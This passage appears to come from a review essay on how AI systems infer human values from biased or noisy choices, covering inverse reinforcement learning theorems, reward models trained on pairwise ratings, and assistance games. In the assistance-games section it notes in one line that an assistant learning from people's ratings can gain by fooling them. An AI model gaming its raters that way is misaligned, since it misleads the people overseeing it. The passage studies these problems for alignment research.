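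Hsee and Weber (1997) found a different kind of mistake. Participants predicted that others would be more risk-seeking than themselves, for losses as well as gains, even when accurate predictions earned money. The difference vanished when the other person was vivid rather than abstract. Because people often take risks to avoid a loss, predictions that others would take even more risk are further from risk neutrality, whereas Faro and Rottenstreich found predictions that were closer to it. The idea that people think others are rational therefore describes only some predictions well.

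This mistake matters when people judge how human a model seems. Suppose 22% of real customers take a gamble, but most observers would guess 40%. Judges who rely on their expectations will find a simulated customer who takes it 40% of the time more lifelike than one who takes it 22% of the time, although the second matches real customers exactly. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why models can seem human while choosing too rationally, but they did not test the idea with human judges. A simulated customer who always followed expected value might still seem odd to Faro and Rottenstreich's observers, who correctly expected people to avoid risk in some situations and seek it in others.

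### What the candy and shock rankings leave open

GPT-4o's 0.97 measures agreement with the students, not accuracy. The choosers were not real, so neither experiment measured what they liked. The choices also contain no known bias. A shopper might take a bag because it was nearest the checkout, or because she buys the same one every week out of habit. An observer who knew this should infer less from her choice, but the cards include no such information. Without a reason to suspect a mistake, the rational inference may be the right one.

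A ranking is also weak evidence of how much error the observer allows for. Jern and colleagues found that a model of perfectly rational choosers ranks these choices in nearly the same way as the noisy model. In the worked example, increasing β from 1 to 5, which assumes a much more reliable chooser, raises the chance that X is worth 2 from 62% to 75% after the person chooses X over A, and from 72% to 99% after the person chooses X over four candies. The order stays the same, but an assistant that was 99% sure might stop offering the person anything else. The high correlations are therefore compatible with very different assumptions about human error. The experiment with repeated choices could distinguish between these assumptions, but Liu and colleagues did not give it to the language models.

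### Tests with a known answer

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. The larger amount fully explains these choices, so they give no reason to think that people like Tenits for their own sake. GPT-4o still inferred a preference for Tenits in every response. When asked to make their own choices, GPT-4o and a second model, Qwen 2.5, favored the currency that people had picked, about as strongly as in a version where people had given up money to get it.

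This is a failure to reason rationally about a choice, since anyone who assumed that people want more money would see that the currency is irrelevant. It is hard to reconcile with the candy experiment, where GPT-4o could not have matched the students so closely without accounting for the size of the bags. The wording of the prompt may explain some of the difference, because the choices came after a statement that people "tend to treat them differently", which comes close to stating that people have a favorite currency.

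Tests on real people are harder to find. The most informative is in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), where models acted as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, a model saw three flights that differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. It recommended one and then learned which the user wanted.

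At first, the users were simulated and always chose the flight that best fit their preferences. Qiu and colleagues compared the language models with a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by treating 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after each choice. The language models, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, did much worse than this program, and most barely improved after the first round. In follow-up tests on Gemma 2 9B, one of the smaller models, using chain of thought or increasing the number of rounds from five to 30 made little difference.

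The models may have learned more about the users than their recommendations suggest. Qiu and colleagues asked them to rate the user's preferences, such as price on a scale from 1 to 5, and calculated the best flight from the ratings. The calculated recommendations were generally more accurate than the models' own, and the two agreed less than half the time. Gemma's recommendations did not improve even when the researchers gave it the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences. A model can therefore make a bad recommendation because it fails to use a preference it has correctly inferred.

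Next, 500 real people stated their preferences and chose from five sets of flights. Their choices did not always fit what they had said, and every assistant was less accurate than it had been with simulated users. The ordinary language models did well from the start but did not improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues say the models started well because travelers are predictable and mostly like cheap flights. If so, the models were relying on what people want in general and learning little about each user.

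Qiu and colleagues also trained three of the smaller models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant. The trained models did slightly worse than the Assistant with simulated users but better with real people. The Assistant updates on whether each set of preferences is compatible with the user's choice, so if a traveler who wants the cheapest flight misreads a price, that one mistake can rule out her true preferences. The Assistant's poor performance with real people is the closest these studies come to evidence that an inverse model does worse when it assumes too much rationality. However, the language models may have done better because they kept their knowledge that travelers like low prices through the training, whereas the Assistant started without that assumption.

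Another weakness of the score is that it gave an assistant credit for matching what people chose. If a traveler says she cares most about avoiding stops and then takes the cheapest flight, which has two, she may have chosen badly or misstated her priorities. An assistant that predicted the cheapest flight would get credit in both cases.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) introduced errors by making some of the simulated users' choices random. When users made no errors, the Gemma model that had learned from the Bayesian Assistant gave the same recommendation as that program 84% of the time. Making one choice in five random did not significantly change this agreement, but making three random lowered it. These results measure agreement with the program rather than with the user's real preferences.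 Random choices are also easier to handle than a consistent habit, such as always taking the first flight on the list.

Another approach is to ask people whether an inference is right. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), participants chose between pairs of options and then judged written profiles of their own preferences. In one condition, they could remove statements they thought were wrong. The experiment also tested how well the profiles predicted new choices. Asking people directly avoids assuming that every choice reflects what they want, although they may approve a profile that accurately describes their bad habits.

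None of these experiments gave a language model real choices with a known bias and then checked its inferences against an independent measure of what the people wanted. Well before current language models, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman pointed out that people have false beliefs, plan badly and choose inconsistently over time, so a system that treats their choices as nearly optimal can misread what they value. Researchers could adapt the flight task to test for this by preselecting a random flight for each traveler, since many people leave a preselected option in place. A good assistant would infer less from a traveler's choice if the traveler had kept the preselected flight.

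## Mathematical results on learning values from people who choose imperfectly

A woman at a buffet chooses between salad and cake on ten evenings and takes cake eight times. A meal-planning system estimates what each is worth to her by comparing two hypotheses. Under H1, salad is worth 2 and cake is worth 1. Under H2, the values are reversed. The system starts with even odds.

Suppose it assumes noisy rationality with β = 1. The chance that she takes cake on any one evening is then:

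H1: e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.27

H2: e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73

Each cake evening multiplies the odds of H2 by e (about 2.72), and each salad evening divides them by e. The two salad evenings cancel two of the cake evenings. The other six multiply the odds by e⁶, or about 403, so the system assigns a 99.75% probability to her preferring cake.

Now suppose that the sight of the cake adds 2 to its pull at the moment of choice but nothing to its worth once she eats it. A system that knows this calculates different chances of cake:

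H1: e³ / (e³ + e²) = 0.73

H2: e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 0.95

A cake evening is now only slightly less likely under H1 (0.77 times as likely), while a salad evening is 5.67 times as likely, because a woman who preferred cake and was also tempted by it would hardly ever choose salad. The ten evenings multiply the odds of H1 by 0.77⁸ × 5.67², or 3.87 using the unrounded ratios, which gives H1 a probability of 79%.

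The two systems still disagree after observing more evenings. If she takes cake on 80 evenings out of 100, the system that accounts for the pull favors H1 by about 750,000 to 1, while the system that assumes noisy rationality favors H2 by more than 10²⁶ to 1.

### Why behavior alone cannot show what someone wants

Both calculations give 0.73. A woman who prefers cake and feels no pull behaves the same way as a woman who prefers salad and feels a pull of 2, so the system could not tell them apart however many evenings it watched them at this buffet. It could ask the woman it is observing to order from a written menu, where the salad lover would choose cake only 27% of the time. But this helps only if the system assumes that the display distorts her choice. If seeing the cake makes her enjoy it more, her menu orders would mislead the system.

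*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that, in general, a person's behavior alone does not determine her values. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which says how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. An observer who sees only her behavior cannot rule out any reward function, even if he knows what she would do in every possible situation, because for each reward function there is a planner that produces her behavior from it. The proof uses a planner that produces that behavior whatever reward function it receives.

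Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They then show that three absurd descriptions are about as short as any description can be:

- She values nothing, and her planner is simply a list of what she does.
- She values exactly what she does. Each action she takes is worth 1, every other action is worth 0, and she always takes the most valuable one.
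- She hates everything she does. Each action she takes is worth −1, every other action is worth 0, and she always takes the least valuable one.

Any program that describes a planner and a reward function can also produce the behavior, by running the planner on the reward function, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior. Each of the absurd programs is only a few lines longer than that description.

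Favoring the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish the woman's true values from their exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the true description and add an instruction for the planner to reverse them back, the resulting program produces the same behavior and is barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true description is longer than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would lead to the wrong answer. They point out that a true description must specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true description must also specify which choices are mistakes, and people's judgments about that vary with their culture and even with the order of the questions. The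 practical conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture, since a rule that cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposite is already useless for finding them.

So a system needs some assumption about how people go wrong, and it cannot infer that assumption from their behavior. Asking the woman does not avoid this, because saying "I prefer salad" is also behavior, and the system has to assume that her words reflect her values better than her choice of dinner does. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree, which suggests that workable ones exist. The theorem also does not establish how accurate these assumptions need to be.

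### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors three standard models of choice can tolerate. They imagine a system that has unlimited data and so knows exactly how often a person takes each action. The system looks for a reward function that would produce those frequencies if its model of choice were right. Skalse and Abate then compare this reward function with the person's true one in two ways. The easier test is whether both have the same best policy, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The harder test is whether both rank all possible policies in the same order.

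| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policy right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None; the ranking is out of reach even if the person is perfectly rational |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the best action is still the most likely one in every situation | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person also likes to vary her actions) | No simple description | A wrong weight on variety only |

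Assuming noisy rationality is thus much safer than assuming perfect rationality, but the middle column shows where it fails. If the display added only 0.5 to the pull of the cake, a woman who preferred salad would still choose salad 62% of the time. The system would underestimate how strongly she prefers salad but would still infer that she prefers it. When the display adds 2, she chooses the cake more often, and the system wrongly infers that she prefers cake.

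The harder test matters when the best option is unavailable. Suppose salad is worth 3 to her, fruit 2 and cake 1, and the display adds 1.5 to the cake's appeal. She then takes salad most often, followed by cake and then fruit. The system correctly serves salad, but when the salad runs out it serves cake, even though fruit is worth more to her.

A wrong β is harmless in this analysis because it scales all the values by the same factor. For the same reason, changing β cannot correct a bias. If a designer who worries that people are unreliable lowered β from 1 to 0.1, the system would give H2 a probability of 65% after the ten evenings instead of 99.75%. It would be less confident, but no positive β would make it favor H1.

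None of the three models is robust to a mistake about how much the person discounts the future or about what her actions lead to. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct answer, but they could not check this in their first analysis because it only classified pairs of reward functions as equivalent or not.

### How large the errors can get

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance, which is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They found that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which is very large.

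A system that assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can mistake indifference for a strong desire. For example, someone whose discount factor is 0.99 values a dollar tomorrow at 99 cents today, so she is indifferent to receiving $1,000,000 today and paying back $1,010,101 tomorrow. To someone with a discount factor of 0.98, the same loan is worth about $10,000. A reward function can contain arbitrarily large offsetting amounts like these, which have no effect on behavior at one discount factor but dominate it at another. Economists' estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so some error is almost certain. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might prevent the worst results, provided that the true one is not among them.

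They also proved that in any model where behavior changes smoothly with values, including noisy rationality, a tiny change in behavior can reverse the inferred ranking. For example, if salad is worth 1.01 to someone and cake 1.00, she takes salad 50.25% of the time, and if the values are swapped she takes it 49.75% of the time. A change of half a percentage point therefore moves the distance from 0 to 1. This reversal does her little harm, since she hardly cares which one she eats, but the distance doesn't reflect that because it first rescales all reward functions to the same size.

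Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also begin with a negative result. They consider actions on a continuous scale, such as thermostat settings. For any set of observations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the system assumes but whose values are very far from those it infers. Suppose someone sets the thermostat to 20.137 degrees. The constructed person is strongly drawn to that exact setting, but only if she likes the cold. The system's model of her leaves out this quirk, so it infers that she likes ordinary room temperature. The quirk covers such a narrow range of settings that it barely changes her overall behavior.

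Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the points a system happens to observe. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that exclude such cases, and proved this bound:

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between real and assumed choices

The divergence measures how badly the assumed probabilities predict what the person does, and is 0 when they match the person's actual choice probabilities. The constant c is larger when a small change in values makes a clear difference to how well they explain the choices. If the bound holds, improving the model of human choice lowers the limit on the error. The bound holds when choices are "strongly log-concave" in the values, which roughly means that as chocolate becomes more valuable to someone, she never goes back to choosing vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem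 that violates this condition, so a designer can't assume it holds.

In the cake example, the bound does not rule out a large error in the inferred values, because the model of choice is badly wrong. If the woman prefers salad, the noisy-rationality model predicts that she takes cake on 27% of evenings, but she takes it on 73%.

Skalse and Abate object that the bound measures error by the difference between the inferred and true numbers. Two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all options in opposite orders, as with the woman who is nearly indifferent. They also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. I think the second objection is more serious. The first is partly a disagreement about whether reversing a very weak preference counts as a large error, and such a reversal would matter little if an assistant only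 had to choose the woman's dinner.

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then had a system infer the pad's position from the imitator's flying. As the researchers made the system's model of the pilot more like the imitator, its estimate improved steadily, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the system had only one number to infer. The researchers also knew the right answer because they had placed the pad themselves, whereas nobody has a known right answer when inferring a person's values.

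### When irrational choices reveal more

A perfectly rational woman who valued cake at 1.1 and salad at 1 would choose cake every evening, and so would one who valued cake at 5 and salad at 1. If both women were noisily rational with β = 1, the first would choose cake 52% of the time and the second 98% of the time, so an observer who saw enough choices could tell them apart.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that in some problems a rational person's behavior reveals nothing about which of many reward functions she has, while a noisily rational person's behavior identifies it exactly. They also simulated eight kinds of imperfect chooser, including people who were shortsighted, overoptimistic or averse to losses. In small random problems with 64 possible reward functions, every kind except the loss-averse could reveal more than a rational person did, if the bias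 had the right strength and the observer knew exactly what it was.

One simulation involved a driver merging into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead slipped in between two cars whether she cared a lot about speed or only a little. A driver who planned three steps ahead did the same if she cared little about speed, but tried to overtake by leaving the road if she cared a lot. Watching the farsighted driver gave an observer almost no information about which of four possible reward functions she had, while watching the shortsighted one removed about half of the uncertainty.

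The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume noisy rationality while the simulated person had some other bias, the inference was sometimes worse than making none. In the cake example, a system that ignored the ten evenings would give H1 a probability of 50%, while the system that assumes noisy rationality gives it 0.25%. If she does prefer salad, the second estimate is further from the truth.

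Models with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than noisy rationality, as did models with a slightly wrong kind of bias, such as a different form of shortsightedness. In the cake example, a system that accounted for the display but set its pull at 3 instead of 2 would assign H1 a probability of 95%. With a pull of 1.5 the probability would be 51%, and with a pull of 1 it would be only 16%. In the last case the system would still favor the wrong hypothesis, but with much less confidence than a system that ignored the display.

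This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's finding that a slightly wrong discount rate can ruin the inference. But they looked for the worst case among all reward functions, while Chan and colleagues averaged over a small set of simple ones that excluded cases like million-dollar loans. Chan and colleagues' result is the better guide if human values are more like the simple set, but neither paper has evidence on whether they are.

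Chan and colleagues used simulated people because researchers need to know a person's true values to score an inference about them. Working out a real person's values from her choices or statements already requires an assumption about her biases. This problem applies to the whole field, so the damage from a misspecified human model is well established for simulated people, whose values the researchers wrote down, but much harder to measure for real people.

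### Options the person never considered

A system can also be wrong about what someone was choosing from. The colleague in the earlier example who walked to the noodle bar may not have known about the new burger place. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping and misses a cheaper packet with more peanuts beside it. A robot that thinks she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

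Noisy rationality does not protect against this, because its formula compares the chosen option with every option on a list that somebody has to write. Freedman and colleagues simulated people finding routes across a grid with patches of lava, and varied how the robot's list of possible routes differed from the person's. They measured how much worse the robot did than it would have with the right list.

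Some mistakes about which options a person considered cause no loss on average. Suppose the best route is on both the person's actual list and the list the robot assumes, so the person would pick it from either. The robot then becomes overconfident if its list is too short and underconfident if its list is too long. Swapping the two lists turns any loss into an equal gain, so the two mistakes cancel out if they are equally common. In practice they may not be, since it is easier to assume that a person considered every route than to guess which ones they missed.

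Results were worst when the robot's list included the best route, which the person was not considering, but left out some routes the person was considering. The average loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list contained all the person's routes as well as the best one. For example, a commuter who can catch only two trains, both packed, might take the slightly emptier one. If a system's list omits the fuller train and includes several empty ones she could not have caught, her choice is the most crowded train on the list. The system would then infer that she likes crowds, when in fact she prefers emptier trains.

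Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should make the robot's list of options too long rather than too short, because a long list is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. A longer list would help with the commuter but not with the shopper, whose better option was already on the list.

### Learning the errors along with the values

A system can consider several kinds of error and infer which one fits, instead of assuming one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a system that jointly infers a person's values, beliefs, noise and shortsightedness. It models shortsightedness as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the delay (here in days). A person choosing between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days compares 100/31 = 3.23 with 110/32 = 3.44, so she plans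 to wait for the $110. On day 30, she compares 100/1 = 100 with 110/2 = 55, so she takes the $100.

In the main example, someone walks through a neighborhood with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. If she takes the shortest route toward the cafe and ends up in a donut shop on the way, the system infers either that her choices are very erratic or that she failed to foresee the temptation. If she takes a long detour around the donut shop to reach the cafe, it infers that she may have foreseen it. She ate donuts on two of three walks, but the system put the probability that she preferred the cafe at 59%. A system that did not model hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts.

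A probability of 59% is a weak conclusion, but it is based on only three walks. The probability was higher when the system's initial assumptions included less random error, so it depends partly on what the designers believed beforehand. Evans and colleagues also showed similar walks to people, who rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. The system's reasoning therefore matches people's, but both could be wrong. The system can also find only the biases its designers included in it. If the woman went into the donut shop to meet a friend, the system would have to attribute her visit to temptation, a false belief or random error.

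Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer people's goals without a list of biases specified in advance. They trained a neural network to model how a person plans, so that it could in principle learn any bias from examples. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behavior alone is not enough to identify a person's goals, so each version of the method added an assumption. In one version, the system was given the person's goals in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks and used them to learn how she planned. In the other, it was given none of her goals but started from a network trained to plan almost perfectly, then adjusted the network and the inferred goals together.

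The tests used 12 simulated people, half of them noisy, who moved around grids collecting rewards. The researchers scored each method by the share of the available reward an ideal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals. Assuming perfect rationality gave 67% on average, and assuming noisy rationality gave 80%. Learning the planner gave 90% with known goals and 86% with the near-perfect start.

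The next table covers only the simulated person who planned perfectly. It adds one method that learned the planner and the goals together from scratch, and another that used an exact planning formula instead of the neural network.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly in new grids | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, known goals | 62% | 87% |
| Learned planner, near-perfect start | 64% | 89% |
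| Learned planner, from scratch | 72% | 3% |
| Exact planning formula | 26% | 98% |

The method that best predicted her moves learned almost nothing about what she wanted, while the one that predicted them worst learned the most. Several moves are often equally good in these grids, so a low prediction score need not mean a bad model. The experiment illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without an assumption that ties the planner to sensible behavior, a network can fit the moves with goals unrelated to hers. A language model could therefore become much better at predicting people's choices without becoming better at inferring their values.

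Shah and colleagues conclude that a neural network's imprecision hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. Their figures support this for the six simulated people without noise, where the exact formula always beat the learned planners. With noisy people, the formula sometimes did very badly, scoring 9% in two cases, and its average over all 12 simulated people was 72%, below both versions of the learned planner. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so imprecision may be less of an obstacle now, but an extra assumption is still needed.

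Both assumptions are also hard to satisfy outside a simulation. Researchers rarely know for certain what a person wants in thousands of tasks. The method assumes that she plans the same way in all of them, but someone may be more careful with money than with food.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Some errors go away with experience. A new subscriber to a film service may watch westerns and comedies for a month before discovering that she likes thrillers best. A system that treats her first month of choices as evidence of settled tastes will be wrong about her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what she likes.

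They first assume only that she is a "no-regret" learner, which means that her average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks toward zero. The observer can then find her favorite simply by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much she values everything else, because once she has settled on thrillers, her choices no longer reveal whether she prefers comedies or westerns.

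The observer can learn more if the viewer's choices follow the noisy-rationality formula and her estimates of her own tastes become accurate over time. She then keeps watching the occasional comedy, and an observer who knows β can use the long-run frequencies to infer how much she values each kind of film. As in Chan and colleagues' results, noise helps an observer who models it correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave some related guarantees as conjectures.

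These results cover people who choose badly because they are inexperienced, but not people who do so out of habit. If the woman at the buffet prefers salad, she gives up 1 unit of value on eight evenings out of ten, and she may still be doing so ten years later. In that case her average loss never shrinks, so the guarantee for no-regret learners does not apply to her.

### Ratings of pairs of responses

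Developers usually tune a language model by asking people which of two responses is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, which gives each response a score r, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The standard formula for the probability that a rater picks response A over response B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. Freedman and colleagues likewise treat a comparison as a noisy choice between two options. None of the theorems or experiments in this section involved a language model, so their implications for tuning depend on the shared formula.

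Some of the problems are milder when a rater compares two finished responses. The system has a record of which two responses were offered, although not of whether the rater read both to the end. The rater also makes a single choice rather than a series of choices that lead to one another, so the result about discount rates has no direct counterpart. That problem may return if the rater has to guess what would happen to somebody who followed the advice, because the rater's beliefs about consequences then affect the rating.

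A consistent bias in raters' choices also distorts what a reward model learns. Suppose that an accurate answer is worth 2 to raters who check it, a polished but less accurate one is worth 1, and polish adds 2 to an answer's appeal at first glance. Raters who judge at first glance will pick the polished answer 73% of the time, and the reward model will score it 1 point higher than the accurate one. More ratings would not correct this, because they would look the same as ratings from people who really do prefer polish.

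The formula also assumes that the same β applies to every pair, which fails when some pairs are harder to compare than others. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is the next best, and C is a copy of B with an obvious mistake. A is written so differently from B and C that raters can hardly compare them, and they prefer A to each of the others only 51% of the time. They prefer B to C 99% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair gets the same number of ratings, the formula ranks each answer by the sum of its win rates against the other two, which is 1.02 for A, 1.48 for B and 0.50 for C, so the reward model puts B first.

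Skalse and Abate show that noisy rationality identifies the best option if people choose it most often, but their result does not cover this case. It requires choices that the assumed model could have produced, and no three scores could produce these percentages. If A barely beats both B and C, all three scores must be almost equal, so B could not beat C 99% of the time.

Raters also differ in what they prefer. If 60 out of 100 always prefer a short answer and the other 40 always prefer a long one, nobody has made a mistake. The reward model scores the short answer 0.41 points higher, as it would for a single rater who slightly preferred short answers but chose the long one by mistake 40% of the time. A language model that only maximized this score would give short answers to everyone. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that reward learning does not specify whose values to learn or how to combine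 them, and a better model of individual error would not settle those questions.

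## Models and trials of AI assistance to imperfect decision-makers

An assistant that knows exactly what someone wants can still help them badly if it wrongly predicts what they will do with its help. Suppose a woman is choosing among ten phone contracts, one of which suits her best. The assistant can show her all ten or a shortlist of three. The shortlist includes the best contract 80% of the time, and when it does, she picks that contract 90% of the time, so she ends up with the best contract 72% of the time. With the full list, she would find it only 40% of the time, but the assistant believes she would find it 95% of the time, so it shows her all ten.

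This assistant is right about the contracts and her tastes, but its false belief about how well she searches a list is enough to reverse its decision and lower her chance of success by 32 percentage points. An overestimate is not always harmful. If the assistant put her success rate at 70%, which is also much too high, it would still choose the shortlist, because 70% is below 72%.

The assistant would soon discover its mistake if it learned whether users had chosen the best contract. If people found the best contract 95% of the time, four or fewer users in a group of ten would find it about three times in a million. But an assistant usually sees only that the user chose something and thanked it.

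The formula for noisy rationality also implies that longer lists cause more mistakes. If the best contract is worth 2 to her and each of the others is worth 1, then with β at 1 she picks the best one 23% of the time from ten contracts and 58% of the time from three. With β at 4, she picks it 86% and 96% of the time. A shortlist of three that includes the best contract 80% of the time therefore gives her a better chance of picking it than the full list does when β is 1 (46% against 23%), but a worse chance when β is 4 (77% against 86%). A wrong β was harmless when Skalse and Abate's system only had to infer what someone values, but here it leads to the wrong kind of help.

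A shortlist helps a user by withholding information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an assistant that fully shares a user's goals can have a reason to withhold information, if the user is noisily rational and makes more errors when she has complete information.

Medical answers can overload people in the same way. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models advise patients on where to seek care, warns against long answers that combine self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, because a lay reader can't easily tell from them what to do now.

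In other cases, the assistant misreads the goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soups for points. Onion soup is the efficient choice in this kitchen, but a player who dislikes onions collects tomatoes instead. An AI partner trained only with point-maximizing partners spoils her plan.

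An assistant can also rely on the user to do things she won't do. For example, if it expects her to mention any medicine she takes, it will conclude from her silence that she takes none. It also has less reason to check a figure if it expects her to notice when the figure is wrong.

### Assistance games

Researchers study these problems with a mathematical model called an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal θ that only the person knows. If the person acts by rule H and the assistant by rule A, both want to maximize:

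J(H, A) = E[Σ γᵗ × R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ)]

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, hₜ and aₜ are the two players' actions, R is the reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The assistant can learn about θ only from what it observes, so it may do better to watch or ask before it acts. An assistant that learns from people's ratings can gain by fooling them, but this one can't, because its reward depends on the person's real goal.

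The value of a question depends on the assistant's model of the person. Suppose a travel assistant is 70% sure that a user wants a refundable ticket. Booking the right kind scores 1, booking the wrong kind scores −1, and asking subtracts 0.1. Booking the refundable ticket without asking scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the user always answers correctly, asking first scores 0.9. But if she finds the fare terms confusing and answers correctly only 60% of the time, an assistant that asks and then obeys averages 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1, which is worse than not asking. An assistant that knew her error rate would either skip the question or explain the terms first.

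Solving an assistance game for a fixed H means finding the best A for that model of the person. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested what happens when H is wrong. They trained some AI players for Overcooked with copies of themselves, so these players learned to play as if their partner were as skilled as they were. They trained others with a model that imitated human play. The self-trained players did very well with their own copies, but when paired with the human model they did significantly worse than the players trained with imitated human play. A study with real people found the same pattern, though it was weaker. This is direct evidence that the choice of human model affects how well an AI works with people. It doesn't isolate the effect of assuming rationality, because two copies can also develop shared habits, such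 as always passing on the left, that a perfectly rational stranger would not know.

### Users who act in order to inform

Someone who knows that an assistant is learning from her may choose her actions partly to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether a robot should assume that people do this. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a destination and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal person takes any good route, so if grass is allowed she is as likely to use the pavement as the grass. A pedagogic person would cross the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person stays on the pavement, a robot that expects her to be pedagogic confidently concludes that grass is forbidden, while a robot that expects her to be literal draws the same conclusion only weakly.

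Either robot can be wrong about the person, but Milli and Dragan prove that one mistake is never worse than the other. The four pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. literal robot, pedagogic person
3. literal robot, literal person
4. pedagogic robot, literal person

The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so the two do at least as well together as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. A pedagogic person adapts her behavior to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person would. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so she does at least as well with it as with a pedagogic robot. The proof allows the person to be irrational in any way, as long as her attempts to teach don't make things worse.

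They then used data from 60 people who had moved through grids with three colors of tile, each color either safe or penalized. The robot had to infer from someone's path which of the eight combinations of safe and penalized colors was correct. Some participants earned points only for their own path. Others knew that a learner would see their path and that they would also earn the learner's points. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach. The pedagogic model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did.

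Giving the robot a more accurate model of the teachers did not help. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a small example, adapted here to a repair shop. Of three customers who want a refund, two write "refund" and one writes "it's broken". Of six who want a repair, four write "fix it" and two write "it's broken". A model that predicts these proportions exactly, but treats the two goals as equally common, rates a refund and a repair as equally likely when a customer writes "it's broken". A worse model also treats the goals as equally common, but overestimates the share of repair customers who write "it's broken" as two-thirds instead of one-third. It gives a two-thirds chance that a customer who writes "it's broken" wants a repair, which is the true proportion, because its error about behavior cancels its error about how common the goals are.

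The pedagogic assumption requires users to be highly rational. A chatbot makes this assumption when it treats a short request as complete. A cooperative, well-informed user who asks for "a cheap hotel in Rome" without mentioning a wheelchair probably doesn't need step-free access, but a real user may need it and have forgotten to say so.

### An assistant for building houses

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each incorrect block. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, then searches through possible sequences of moves for a good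 one.

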